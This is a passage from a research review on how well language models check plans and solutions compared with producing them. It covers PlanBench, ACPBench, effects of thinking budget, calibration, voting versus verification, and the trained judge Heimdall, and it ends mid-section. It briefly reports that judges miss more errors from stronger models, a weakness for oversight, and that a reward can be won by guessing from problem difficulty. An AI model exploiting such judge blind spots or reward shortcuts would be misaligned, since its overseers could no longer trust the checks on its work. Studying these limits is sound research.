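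On ordinary Blocksworld, GPT-4 accepted 19% of flawed plans and rejected 15% of valid ones, for a balanced accuracy of 83%. (The study also reports a raw accuracy of 72%, which doesn't match its error counts.) On Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 rejected 97% of valid plans. Its raw accuracy was still 80% because most of the plans were flawed, but its balanced accuracy was 51%, about the same as guessing.

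After correction for chance, GPT-4 scored 66% at judging ordinary plans and 40% at making them. On the disguised problems, it scored 2% at judging and 4% at making plans. GPT-4 was therefore better at judging plans than making them only when the names were familiar, even though the procedure for checking a plan doesn't depend on the names.

### o1 on PlanBench

The same research group tested o1-preview, the first version of o1, and o1-mini soon after their release. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reported the first results in September, and *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) extended them in October. Both use PlanBench, a set of planning tests the group developed in 2022. The main set has 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks and plans of 2 to 16 steps.

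o1-preview solved 97.8% of these problems. The best ordinary model, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6%. On the Mystery version, o1-preview solved 52.8%, while no ordinary model reached 5%. The team also replaced the names with random strings, in case o1 had seen the older disguise in training, and o1-preview still solved 37.3%. o1-mini was weaker. It solved 56.6% of the ordinary problems, fewer than Llama, but its 19.1% on the Mystery version was well above any ordinary model.

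o1-preview did much worse on problems that need longer plans. It solved only 23.6% of 110 ordinary Blocksworld problems that need at least 20 steps, and most of the ones it solved need fewer than 28. The October evaluation added Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, and o1-preview solved 12.7% of 55 problems. According to the September evaluation, a cap on o1-preview's reasoning tokens may have lowered its scores.

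o1-preview was also expensive, at about $42 per 100 problems, compared with 65 cents for GPT-4o. It took 40 seconds on an average ordinary problem. Fast Downward, a classical planner (a program that searches for plans), solved all 600 in under 0.3 seconds each on a personal computer.

### Recognizing that no plan exists

These scores measure plan-making, but both evaluations also include one test of judgement, which is whether o1-preview could recognize an impossible problem. This is harder than checking a plan, because one pass can show that a particular plan fails, while showing that a problem is impossible takes a proof that covers every plan. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) notes that programs can produce and certify such proofs.

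The team made 100 of the small problems impossible by adding a condition of the form "this block is on that block" to each goal. In Blocksworld, such a goal is impossible only if its conditions contradict each other, for example by requiring one block to be on two others at once. A model could therefore recognize an impossible problem without searching for a plan.

o1-preview identified 27 of the 100 as impossible. It returned an empty plan for 19 and wrote out a full, necessarily invalid plan for the other 54. With random names, it identified only 16, and it also called 11.5% of the solvable problems impossible. Its balanced accuracy was therefore about 64% with ordinary names and 52% with random ones. Earlier models almost never called any problem impossible, so this was some progress, but with random names o1-preview's judgements were barely better than guessing.

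### o1 with an external checker

In October, Valmeekam and colleagues also put o1 in a loop with an external checker, which sent back feedback on each failed attempt for up to ten rounds. On the long Blocksworld problems, o1-preview's accuracy rose from 24% to 98% within seven rounds, and the cost from $52 to $139. On Sokoban, its accuracy rose from 13% to 44%. o1-mini improved much less, from 1% to 10% on the long Blocksworld problems and from 11% to 13% on Sokoban.

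So o1-preview could find valid plans for nearly all of the long Blocksworld problems, but its first answer was usually invalid. It might have caught many of those failures by checking its work better as it reasoned. The experiment measured how much o1-preview gained from a reliable judge, but unlike the GPT-4 study, it included no runs in which o1 judged the plans, so it didn't test how good a judge o1-preview was.

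### Plan-making since o1

Plan-making has improved a great deal since then. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, tested models on 360 new problems from eight domains of the 2023 International Planning Competition. These are far harder than PlanBench's, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld. The models could not use tools, and VAL checked every plan. The results, updated in 2026, include a version with random names:

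| Planner or model | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| Scorpion Maidu (best classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-4.1 (not a reasoning model) | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro beat the best classical planner on ordinary names and nearly matched it on random ones. Its reasoning traces show that it often recognized four of the eight domains despite the random names, so familiarity may have helped. But in the four domains it never recognized, it solved only seven fewer problems than with ordinary names. Its results varied by domain. In Rovers, for example, it solved 16 of 45 problems, while Scorpion Maidu solved 31. The classical planners also used far less computing power.

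Models do less well on everyday planning, such as scheduling staff, arranging travel and allocating supplies. *PlanningBench* (Zhao, Xu et al., 2026) tested 18 models and settings on 467 such problems, each with a checklist of requirements. The best, GPT-5.4 at its highest effort setting, met 92% of the requirements on average but met all of them on only 63% of the problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro met all of them on 53% of the problems, and DeepSeek-R1 on 33%.

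The gap between 92% and 63% suggests that GPT-5.4 does not reliably check its finished plans. The prompt contains everything needed to check a plan, so a careful final check should reveal most missed requirements, though the model may sometimes notice a problem and be unable to fix it. The scores also depend on the judgement of GPT-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI that compared each plan with its checklist.

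### Direct tests of plan checking

PlanBench includes a plan-verification task, but the o1 evaluations did not use it. Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2024) tested o1 on plan checking directly in *ACPBench*, which covers 13 planning domains. In its validation task, models get a sequence of actions and answer either a yes/no question or a four-option question about it. The four options are that the sequence contains a malformed action, contains an action whose preconditions fail, misses the goal, or is a valid plan. Each format has 130 questions.

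The table compares these scores with the same models' plan-making scores from PlanBench. For validation, it shows each model's higher score from two prompts.

| Model | Plan-making, Blocksworld | Plan-making, Mystery | Validation, yes/no | Validation, four options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.5% | 0% | 61.5% | 53.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.6% | 0.8% | 84.5% | 62.9% |
| o1-mini | 56.6% | 19.1% | 83.1% | 56.2% |
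| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% | 90.0% | 70.8% |

o1-preview was the best judge and the best planner. Whether its judging improved as much as its planning depends on the comparison. Relative to GPT-4o, its plan-making score on ordinary Blocksworld was 62 points higher, and its yes/no validation score was 57 points higher after correction for chance. Relative to Llama, the differences were 35 and 11 points. On the four-option questions, its corrected lead was only 23 points over GPT-4o and 10 over Llama.

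These comparisons are rough because the plan-making problems all come from Blocksworld. The validation test also favored o1. Kokel and colleagues capped the ordinary models at 1,024 tokens per answer but did not cap o1, and o1-preview averaged about 5,700 tokens per four-option question.

In a harder version of the task, from *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025), models must find the first action in a sequence whose preconditions fail. o1-mini got 78% right and o1-preview at most 66%. Although o1-preview was worse at this check, it beat o1-mini at the task closest to making a plan, choosing an action that leads toward the goal, where it got 80% right.

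Newer models are much better at finding the error. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the same benchmark on open models in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*. Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-12B, both with thinking on, each found the first failing action in 93.1% of plans. This is the clearest sign that plan checking has improved since o1, but every sequence contains an error, so the test cannot measure how often a judge rejects a valid plan. The errors are also planted, like those in PRMBench, by swapping one action in a valid plan for an impossible one.

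The same two models did far worse at judging what can never happen. When asked to name a fact that could never become true from the current state, or to say that none exists, Qwen got 57% right and Gemma 47%. When asked to do the same for an action that could never become possible, both scored below 8%. Like the impossible problems that o1-preview failed to recognize, these questions depend on every reachable state rather than one given sequence. Across the models in the study, greater size and longer reasoning helped with following a sequence of actions but did little to help with these questions. The largest model tested had 27 billion parameters, so the leading commercial models may do better.

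Huang and colleagues did not measure how well their models make complete plans, and Corrêa and colleagues did not measure how well their models check them, so the two studies don't show that plan checking has improved as much as plan-making. Current models can write valid plans of more than 200 steps, which is some indirect evidence that it has, since both writing and checking such a plan seem to require keeping track of the state. But a checker has to follow whatever route the plan takes, while a planner can choose one that is easy to track. In Blocksworld, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put all the blocks on the table before building anything.

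## Does more thinking time help judging as much as solving?

More thinking time helps models judge work that is clearly right or wrong, and on some tests it helps a great deal. It is still unclear whether it helps judging as much as solving, because few studies vary the thinking budget for both tasks with the same model and the same problems. In the closest study, which covers factual questions, more thinking hardly changed how many facts the models could state, and it made some of them accept more false statements.

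Most comparisons so far were between different models, which also differ in size and training data. This section keeps the model the same and changes only its thinking budget or thinking mode.

### The ideal experiment

An ideal experiment would take one model and one set of problems, each with a correct candidate solution and a flawed one. The model would try to solve every problem and judge every candidate with a budget of 500 tokens, then 1,000, then 2,000 and so on. The candidates would stay the same at every budget, so that they didn't get harder to judge as the model got better at solving. Scores for both tasks would be plotted against budget on the chance-corrected scale, and the judging results would also include separate rates for accepting correct work and rejecting flawed work.

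The solving curve also gives the re-solving baseline at each budget. Suppose a model solves 28% of the problems with 500 tokens and 56% with 12,000, and a quarter of its wrong answers match the wrong candidate's. Re-solving alone would then raise its corrected judging score by 35 points, from 10% to 45%, while its solving score rose by 28. Only a judging curve above that baseline would show that thinking improves checking.

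Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, come closest to this design. They vary effort for both solving and judging and give separate rates for true and false statements, but they test only two effort levels, on facts that a model has to recall rather than work out. Other studies cover only one of the two tasks.

### Solving with larger budgets

In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) measured how well two open 32-billion-parameter models solved 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 at different thinking budgets. The models were DeepSeek-R1-32B (a smaller relative of R1) and s1-32B. Their program cut off the chain of thought when it reached the budget and added the word "Wait" if the model tried to stop early.

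| Thinking budget (tokens) | DeepSeek-R1-32B | s1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 28.2% | 24.8% |
| 2,000 | 37.8% | 33.2% |
| 4,000 | 46.5% | 41.8% |
| 8,000 | 53.8% | 47.1% |
| 12,000 | 55.8% | 47.6% |
| 16,000 | 54.9% | 45.8% |

Correcting for chance would change almost nothing here. Extra thinking helped less as the budget grew. Raising R1-32B's budget from 500 to 4,000 tokens added 18 points to its accuracy, and the next 8,000 tokens added 9. On the MATH dataset, accuracy peaked at about 1,000 tokens for the easiest problems and 7,500 for the hardest.

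The fall after 12,000 tokens is less certain than the rise before it. R1-32B lost 0.9 points, about half a problem out of 60. The study also counts how often a right answer turned wrong between each budget and 16,000 tokens. This count should shrink as the starting budget grows, since fewer steps remain, but the published count rises from 31 to 83. The accuracy figures are better evidence that solving levels off than that it declines.

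*Does Thinking More always Help?* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger decline in smaller models. On grade-school problems, the accuracy of a model with 1.5 billion parameters rose from 82.2% at an average of 385 tokens to 87.3% at 1,100, then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000. But the longest chains of thought came from adding "Wait" each time the model was about to finish, so the result shows that forcing a model to continue when it is ready to answer can reduce accuracy. A model that has a large budget but can stop at any point may not have this problem.

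Zhou, Ling and colleagues looked for the same decline in 312 long responses that R1-32B wrote without being forced to. Accuracy was 54% for responses of 6,000 to 8,000 tokens and 47% for those of 12,000 to 16,000. However, harder problems tend to produce longer responses, so accuracy would fall with length even if the extra thinking did no harm.

When more thinking hurts a solver, the cause is often bad judging. The same team read 80 cases in which R1-32B had reached the right answer and later changed it to a wrong one. In 54 of them, the model had explicitly reconsidered the right answer and wrongly rejected it.

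### Judging with thinking on and off

Some models have a thinking mode that users can turn off, which allows a clean comparison. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested three small Qwen3 models on RewardBench, where a judge sees two responses and picks the better one. Guessing scores 50%. The team showed every pair in both orders, because judges often favor the response in a particular position. These are the results for the largest model, with 4 billion parameters:

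| Type of pair | Thinking off | Thinking on | Gain after correction for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning (mathematics and code) | 77.1% | 96.1% | 38 points |
| Difficult chat | 60.1% | 78.8% | 37 points |
| Safety | 84.2% | 87.7% | 7 points |
| Ordinary chat | 95.1% | 96.1% | 2 points |

Thinking helped a lot on reasoning pairs, where one response is right and the other is wrong. It seems to have done little for ordinary chat, which is closer to a matter of preference, but the model already scored 95% there without thinking. The 1.7-billion-parameter model had more room to improve. Thinking raised its score from 86.5% to 93.0% on ordinary chat and from 65.8% to 86.9% on reasoning. That removed about half of its chat errors and 62% of its reasoning errors, so the difference between the two kinds of task is smaller than it looks in the table.

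Safety is a clearer exception. Thinking left the 1.7-billion-parameter model's safety score almost unchanged, at about 72%, while a written list of criteria raised it to 84.5%. The larger model also scored higher with the criteria (95.3%) than with thinking. This makes sense because these pairs depend on a policy about which requests a model should refuse and how, and a model can't work out someone else's policy just by thinking for longer.

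The smallest model, with 600 million parameters, improved from 52% to 70% on reasoning but stayed below 50% on difficult chat and safety. Thinking therefore doesn't make up for every weakness of a small judge.

Some of the gain on reasoning pairs probably came from the judge solving the problems again itself. In another experiment, the team gave the judge a reference answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With thinking off, this raised the 4-billion-parameter model's reasoning score from 77.1% to 85.7%, a little under half of the gain from thinking. The rest of the gain from thinking could come from better checking, but some of the reference answers may also have been wrong, which would have lowered the judge's score. The study didn't measure how much thinking helped the same models solve these problems, so we can't tell whether judging gained more or less than solving.

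In JudgeBench, a benchmark by Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), each pair contains one objectively correct response and one incorrect response, so judging doesn't depend on preference. GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing, while o1-preview picked the correct response about three times in four. These are different models, so thinking time alone can't explain the gap. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *Variation in Verification* that the JudgeBench study also found that models that solved more of the problems tended to judge them better.

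*LLM-as-Jev* (Li and Wagle, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-4B on a related task across a full range of thinking budgets. The model made 231 small decisions, such as choosing from a list, answering a yes/no question about some evidence, or giving a grade.

| Thinking budget (tokens) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 81.4% |
| 256 | 80.5% |
| 512 | 84.8% |
| 1,024 | 89.2% |
| 2,048 | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 94.8% |

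Budgets of up to 256 tokens brought no clear gain because the model spent its first tokens restating the task. Above that, accuracy rose with each increase in budget, mostly on hard questions. Of the 12 errors left at 4,096 tokens, 11 came from chains of thought that hit the limit, so a larger budget might have helped.

This curve isn't directly comparable to the AIME one because the models and tasks differ, and many of these decisions involve answering a question rather than judging someone's answer. It also stops at 4,096 tokens, where R1-32B was still improving on AIME. Heimdall, a model trained specifically to judge by reasoning at length, is relevant to the separate question of what training can add.

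### Hard problems and strong authors

Averages like these can hide large differences between kinds of candidates. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues had 15 models solve 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about text, and then judge one another's solutions. No model used long reasoning in the main experiments. The team measured a problem's difficulty by how often the 15 models solved it.

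Judges accepted correct answers more often on easy problems, apparently because they often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. On hard problems, 39% of GPT-4o's false rejections contained a mistake in its own solution. Judging this way can be less accurate than guessing. Suppose a question has three options and a judge always picks a wrong one. It will reject every correct candidate and accept the half of the wrong ones that match its own choice. Its balanced accuracy is then 25%, compared with 50% for guessing. Real judges also scored below 50% on the hardest problems about reasoning from text.

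Judges caught wrong answers much less often when a stronger model had written them, while problem difficulty had no consistent effect. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every model had gotten wrong at least once, so the stronger models' errors did not simply come from harder problems.

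Zhou, Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the kinds of errors the models made. Weaker models more often contradicted themselves, made simple arithmetic mistakes or gave no final answer, all of which are easy to spot. Re-solving the problem may also contribute, if the judge is more likely to reach the same wrong answer as a strong model than as a weak one. Some of the strong models' answers may also have been marked wrong only because the benchmark's answer key was mistaken.

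The team then repeated the tests with two judges, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, this time with thinking on. As before, the judges accepted more right answers on easier problems. They also caught more wrong answers on easier problems, which had not happened with thinking off. They still caught fewer of the errors made by strong models than by weak ones, though the decline looks less steep than for judges without long reasoning.

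Longer thinking seems to help a judge most with catching errors in solutions to problems it can already solve. The same pattern would appear if the judge were re-solving each problem and comparing answers, since with time to think it will nearly always get an easy problem right.

Other results from the study show that how well a model judges does not depend only on how well it solves problems. On the easiest mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, yet their balanced accuracy as judges differed by about 10 points. On one group of hard problems, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but both had a balanced accuracy of around 70%. These comparisons are between different models, though, and the study did not test whether a larger thinking budget would produce similar differences.

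### Facts at low and medium effort

Davidson and colleagues tested GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models of three sizes on facts from 2002 to 2024: closing prices of the S&P 500 stock index, scores of professional basketball games, and winning lottery numbers. The models had to state each fact, judge a true statement of it, and judge a false one with slightly changed numbers. The table shows how the results changed when the effort setting went from low to medium. The last column is calculated from the rounded rates in the two columns before it.

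| Model | States the fact | Accepts true statements | Rejects false statements | Judging, corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% → 45% | 82% → 90% | 64% → 61% | 46% → 51% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% → 31% | 71% → 91% | 54% → 43% | 25% → 34% |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0% → 0% | 49% → 69% | 29% → 17% | −22% → −14% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% → 64% | 82% → 86% | 83% → 84% | 65% → 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% → 62% | 89% → 90% | 75% → 77% | 64% → 67% |
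| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 35% → 35% | 78% → 63% | 56% → 63% | 34% → 26% |

More effort did not make the models better at stating facts. GPT 5.4's balanced accuracy as a judge rose slightly, from 73% to 75%, but the model accepted more false statements as well as more true ones, and its false acceptance rate rose from 36% to 39%. The problem is clearer in GPT 5.4 mini, whose balanced accuracy rose from 63% to 67% while its false acceptance rate rose from 46% to 57%.

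A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose a judge can reliably classify 46% of both true and false statements and guesses on the rest, accepting two thirds of them. It will accept 82% of true statements and reject 64% of false ones, as GPT 5.4 did at low effort. If it can reliably classify 51% and accepts 80% of the rest, it will accept 90% of true statements and reject 61% of false ones, as GPT 5.4 did at medium effort. In this simple model, balanced accuracy rises only because the share of statements the judge can reliably classify grows from 46% to 51%. Accepting more of the rest doesn't affect balanced accuracy, because every point gained on true statements is lost on false ones.

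Whether such a change matters depends on what the judge is used for. If half of the statements are true, GPT 5.4 makes fewer mistakes at medium effort, and it would make more only if over about 73% were false. But false acceptances matter to someone who uses a judge mainly to catch errors, and these rose for all three GPT models.

The Gemini models did not follow this pattern. The two larger ones got slightly better at both accepting true statements and rejecting false ones. Flash Lite became less credulous, but it lost more on true statements than it gained on false ones, so its balanced accuracy fell from 67% to 63%. More effort therefore doesn't push all judges in the same direction. (The scores for GPT 5.4 nano are hard to interpret. At low effort it accepted 71% of false statements and only 49% of true ones, which is worse than ignoring the statements. The wording of the questions may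 be responsible.)

Correcting for chance also changes the comparison between judging and generating. Davidson and colleagues report a 28-point gap for GPT 5.4 at low effort, between 73% balanced accuracy at judging and 45% accuracy at stating facts. They define a correction for guessing elsewhere but don't apply it to this comparison. With the correction used here, the model scores 46% at judging and 45% at generating. The two scores at low effort are also within 5 points of each other for every other model except nano. On average, most of the reported gap comes from the yes/no format.

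Models still recognize half-known facts more reliably than they state them. GPT 5.4 could state the scores of basketball games from around 2013 half of the time. It accepted 80% of true scores and rejected 88% of false ones, which is 68% after correcting for guessing. The same study found that small open models trained on invented facts could recognize a new fact before they could state it.

In these results, a little more thinking improved the larger models' judging by 3 to 5 points and didn't improve their generating. This is little evidence about mathematics or code, where a model can use extra tokens to work out an answer, which it can't do with a lottery number. When a model doesn't know a fact, longer thinking may only give it more reasons for a guess. In one chain of thought, Gemini 3.1 Pro had no memory of a draw from 2002, but it accepted the numbers because it reasoned that statements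 in prompts like this one usually come from real records. In another, it took such specific numbers from so long ago as a sign that someone had made them up.

### Confidence after longer thinking

A judge is more useful if it can tell how likely its verdict is to be right, because people can then review the doubtful cases. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, found that longer thinking can make a model's estimates of confidence worse. They showed Gemini 2.5 Flash 300 statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which label findings as low, medium, high or very high confidence, and asked it to guess each statement's label.

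Without thinking, the model guessed 41.7% of the labels correctly. Accuracy rose to as much as 45.0% with a budget of 64 to 192 tokens, fell to 35.7% at 768, and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576. The model also became more overconfident. Its guesses were 6% too high on average without thinking and 21% too high with a budget of 384 tokens. On a similar task about whether substances cause cancer, overconfidence rose from 16% to 36%.

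This task tests whether a model can identify how confident experts are in a claim, which is different from judging how confident it should be in its own verdicts. The labels also depend on evidence that the model may not have had access to. With web search, its accuracy rose to 88%, but the search may have found the labels themselves, which the IPCC prints next to the statements.

Li and Wagle measured the probability that Qwen3.5-4B gave to each option, which is closer to a judge's own confidence. The Brier score, which penalizes confident mistakes most heavily and is better when lower, fell from 0.247 without thinking to 0.136 with 2,048 tokens of thinking. Much of that improvement reflects more right answers. Calibration error, which measures only whether the probabilities match how often the model is right, went from 0.057 without thinking to 0.042 at 1,024 tokens and 0.066 at 2,048.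 Longer thinking made the model right more often but didn't steadily improve its calibration.

### More solutions or more checks?

Anyone with a fixed number of tokens to spend on a problem can sample more solutions or check the ones they have. If a solution costs *s* tokens and a check costs *c*, then *N* solutions with *M* checks each cost

total = *N* × (*s* + *M* × *c*)

If checking a solution takes as much compute as generating one, the compute for eight solutions is also enough for four solutions with one check each. The usual method with eight unchecked solutions is to take the most common answer, and with four checked solutions it is to pick one that the judge accepts.

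The better choice depends on the problem and the judge. Suppose that all wrong attempts at a problem give the same wrong answer and that the judge's errors are independent. A good judge accepts 90% of right solutions and 30% of wrong ones. A lenient judge accepts 95% of right solutions and 83% of wrong ones, the rate at which Qwen2.5-72B accepted Qwen3-32B's errors. The chances of ending up with the right answer are then:

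| Chance that one attempt is right | Vote among 8 attempts | 4 attempts, good judge | 4 attempts, lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 13% | 53% | 33% |
| 70% | 87% | 87% | 73% |

When most attempts are right, voting works as well as a good judge and much better than a lenient one. Voting makes things worse if most attempts are wrong, and then only a good judge helps much. Checking solutions is therefore worthwhile mainly when the right answer turns up but is outnumbered, and only if the judge rejects most wrong solutions.

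Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) studied this trade-off with real models in *When To Solve, When To Verify* and found that voting uses computation more efficiently than checking at most practical budgets. Ghosal and colleagues found that voting can also beat longer thinking. Dividing a budget of 16,000 tokens among several separate attempts and taking a vote raised accuracy by up to 22% over one long chain of thought. Part of that gain arose because they had forced the single chain to continue past the point where its accuracy began to fall.

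Checking solutions can still make a weak solver competitive with a stronger one. Zhou, Xu and colleagues used GPT-4o to filter solutions to moderately difficult mathematics problems by two Gemma 2 models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters. Filtering cut the larger model's lead from 10.3 points to 2.5. It helped the strongest solvers much less, because GPT-4o missed more of their errors. For those solvers, replacing GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as the judge made little difference, which is discouraging for oversight.

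A judge can also use its compute for one long check or several short ones. In tests by Jayarao and colleagues, taking the majority of three verdicts without thinking tripled the compute and raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on reasoning pairs from 77.1% to 77.8%. A single verdict with thinking used about two and a half times as much compute as one without, and raised accuracy to 96.1%. Repeating a quick check mostly repeats its mistakes, so one careful check is a better use of tokens on problems like these. Some studies also compare effort settings for grading proofs, which may have no final answer to re-derive.

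## Can a model be trained to judge by reasoning at length?

A model can be trained to judge by reasoning at length, at least when it judges final answers. A program can compare the model's verdict with a label, so the reinforcement learning that taught models to solve problems can also teach them to judge. The clearest example is Heimdall, a judge that two ByteDance researchers published in April 2025. Training raised its accuracy in judging solutions to AIME problems from 62.5% to 94.5%. It is hard to tell how much of that gain comes from better checking and how much from better re-solving, and judges trained in similar ways transfer unevenly to other tasks.

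### Generative verifiers

The idea of reasoning before giving a verdict is older than reasoning models. Until 2024, a trained verifier for mathematics was usually a language model turned into a classifier, which read a problem and a solution and output a score. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) instead trained models to check each step in writing and then answer whether the solution was correct with "Yes" or "No". They scored each solution by the probability of "Yes", averaged over 32 separate checks.

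In one GSM8K problem, a man cancels a $60 cable package and subscribes to Netflix for $10, plus Hulu and Disney Plus, which cost $10 each with a 20% discount for taking both. The solution being judged treats $10 as the price of Hulu and Disney Plus together, so it prices the pair at $8 instead of $16 and concludes that he saves $42 instead of $34. A classifier gave this solution a score of 0.999. The generative verifier worked out the price of the pair and gave the solution a score of 0.0015.

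Using such a verifier to pick the best of several solutions by Gemini 1.0 Pro raised the share of GSM8K problems solved from 73% to 93.4%. Although it was trained only on grade-school problems, the verifier also picked slightly better than a classifier on college mathematics (56.1% versus 53.0%).

In this supervised training, the model imitated example checks that Gemini 1.0 Pro had written. Zhang and colleagues found that keeping every check with the right verdict gave poor examples, because a guess is right half of the time. They got better examples by showing Gemini a correct solution while it wrote. They also suggested reinforcement learning as a next step, but it has the same weakness, because a model that guesses earns a reward about half of the time, whatever it wrote before the verdict.

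### How Heimdall learned to judge

In *Heimdall*, Shi and Jin (2025) trained a model to judge solutions by reasoning at length. They collected competition problems with known answers and had DeepSeek-R1-32B write 16 solutions to each. A program labeled every solution by comparing its final answer with the known one. They then removed the reasoning trace from each solution and kept only the summary that follows it.

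The judge starts as an existing reasoning model. It reads a problem and a summary, reasons for as long as it needs, and ends with a verdict of 1 for a correct answer or 0 for an incorrect one. The reward is +1 if the verdict matches the label and −1 if it doesn't.

Shi and Jin trained the judge only on problems that had both right and wrong solutions. If all 16 solutions to a hard problem are wrong, the judge can get the full reward by recognizing that the problem is hard and rejecting every solution. If eight are right and eight are wrong, the problem's difficulty doesn't indicate which are right, so the judge has to examine the solutions. The filter weakens this shortcut without removing it, because guessing from difficulty is still rewarded on a problem with 15 right solutions and one wrong one. A training run without the filter did worse, and the difference grew as training went on.

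Accuracy at judging AIME 2024 solutions climbed quickly at first, while response length went up and down. Later, responses grew steadily longer and accuracy leveled off at 94.5%. A majority vote over 64 verdicts raised accuracy to 97.5%. OpenAI's o1-mini, with a plain prompt, scored 80.9% on the same solutions.

Shi and Jin used AIME 2024 to choose which version of the model to keep, so AIME 2025 is the fairer test. On AIME 2025, Heimdall reached 96.0% with voting, and o1-mini scored 75.3%. These are raw accuracies. Accepting every solution would have scored about 54%, because DeepSeek-R1-32B, which wrote the solutions, solved 54.2% of the problems. This baseline matters more with stronger solvers. Heimdall's verdicts on solutions by Gemini 2.5 Pro were 89.9% accurate, but Gemini was right so often that accepting every solution would also have scored well.

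### Checking or re-solving?

Heimdall's training rewards answer checking, although V and colleagues list it among the verifiers that judge the process of a solution. Its labels depend only on the final answer, and it is prompted only to judge whether that answer is correct. Re-solving the problem is a good way to earn this reward, and it may be the only way when the summary of a solution is a single sentence giving the answer.

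Shi and Jin did not compare Heimdall with a judge that simply re-solves each problem, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose a judge can solve 98% of the AIME 2025 problems when the candidate is right and half of them when it is wrong, and that a quarter of its own wrong answers match the candidate's. It solves 76% overall, and comparing answers would give it a raw accuracy of

0.542 × 0.98 + 0.458 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.25) = 93%

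Heimdall's 96.0% is a little higher, but the assumptions are guesses, and small changes to them would remove the difference. Most of Heimdall's score could therefore come from re-solving.

Heimdall's reasoning traces contain real checks. Some follow the solution step by step. Others work backward by testing whether a result fits the conditions in the problem, which can confirm an answer without deriving it. For example, to check a formula that was supposed to describe a sequence, Heimdall computed the first few terms and compared them.

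A small test on proofs is also encouraging, since a proof may have no final answer to compare. DeepSeek-R1-32B wrote proofs for ten olympiad problems, and Shi and Jin changed the prompt to ask whether each step was right. Experts found two correct proofs and eight flawed ones. Heimdall accepted both correct proofs and rejected seven of the flawed ones. In one rejected proof, the members of a hockey team keep changing their votes until they all agree on a captain. The solver had reached the right conclusion but misdescribed how the votes move, and Heimdall objected to that step. Rejecting everything would have scored eight out of ten, so the test is much too small to measure the skill. (DeepSeek later trained a judge on proofs themselves, for DeepSeekMath-V2.)

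Heimdall also judged 8,192 machine-written problems and solutions from NuminaMath, a public training set, and confidently rejected nearly half of them. Shi and Jin checked ten of the solutions it rejected every time, and all ten were flawed. They did not report a similar check of the ones it accepted.

### Choosing among many solutions

A good judge can also improve a solver by picking from its attempts. The simplest rule is to choose the answer with the best average verdict, but an answer that appears only once may get a high average by luck. Shi and Jin subtract a penalty for this uncertainty:

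score = average verdict − α × ln(*NM*) / (*N*ᵢ*M* + 1)

Here *N* is the number of solutions, *M* is the number of checks on each, and *N*ᵢ is the number of solutions that reach answer *i*. The penalty shrinks as more solutions reach the same answer, and α sets the penalty's weight.

Suppose there are 16 solutions with four checks each. Ten solutions give answer A and two give answer B, and the judge prefers B:

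| Answer | Solutions | Average verdict | Score at α = 1 | Score at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.55 | 0.449 | 0.499 |
| B | 2 | 0.80 | 0.338 | 0.569 |

A wins at α = 1 and B wins at α = 0.5. The choice changes at about 0.69. With a very large α, the rule always picks the most common answer, and at α = 0 it uses only the verdicts. Shi and Jin used 0.1, which puts most of the weight on the judge.

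With this rule, DeepSeek-R1-32B's accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 54.2% to 70.0% with 16 times the compute. Voting can also reach 70% without a judge, but it takes more solutions. Unlike voting, Heimdall can raise accuracy further. With 256 solutions per problem and 64 checks per solution, or 16,384 checks per problem, accuracy reached 83.3%, which is four more problems out of 30.

A perfect judge choosing from the same solutions would have got three more problems right than Heimdall, for a score of 93.3%. On four of the problems, only one of the 256 solutions was right, and Heimdall picked it for one of those problems. The other three required spatial reasoning, which Shi and Jin describe as a weakness of the model they started from.

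### Judges for responses without an answer key

Much of what people want models to judge has no known answer. Three other projects from spring 2025 used labels from comparisons between responses. The judge is given two responses, reasons about them, and earns a reward for picking the one labeled better.

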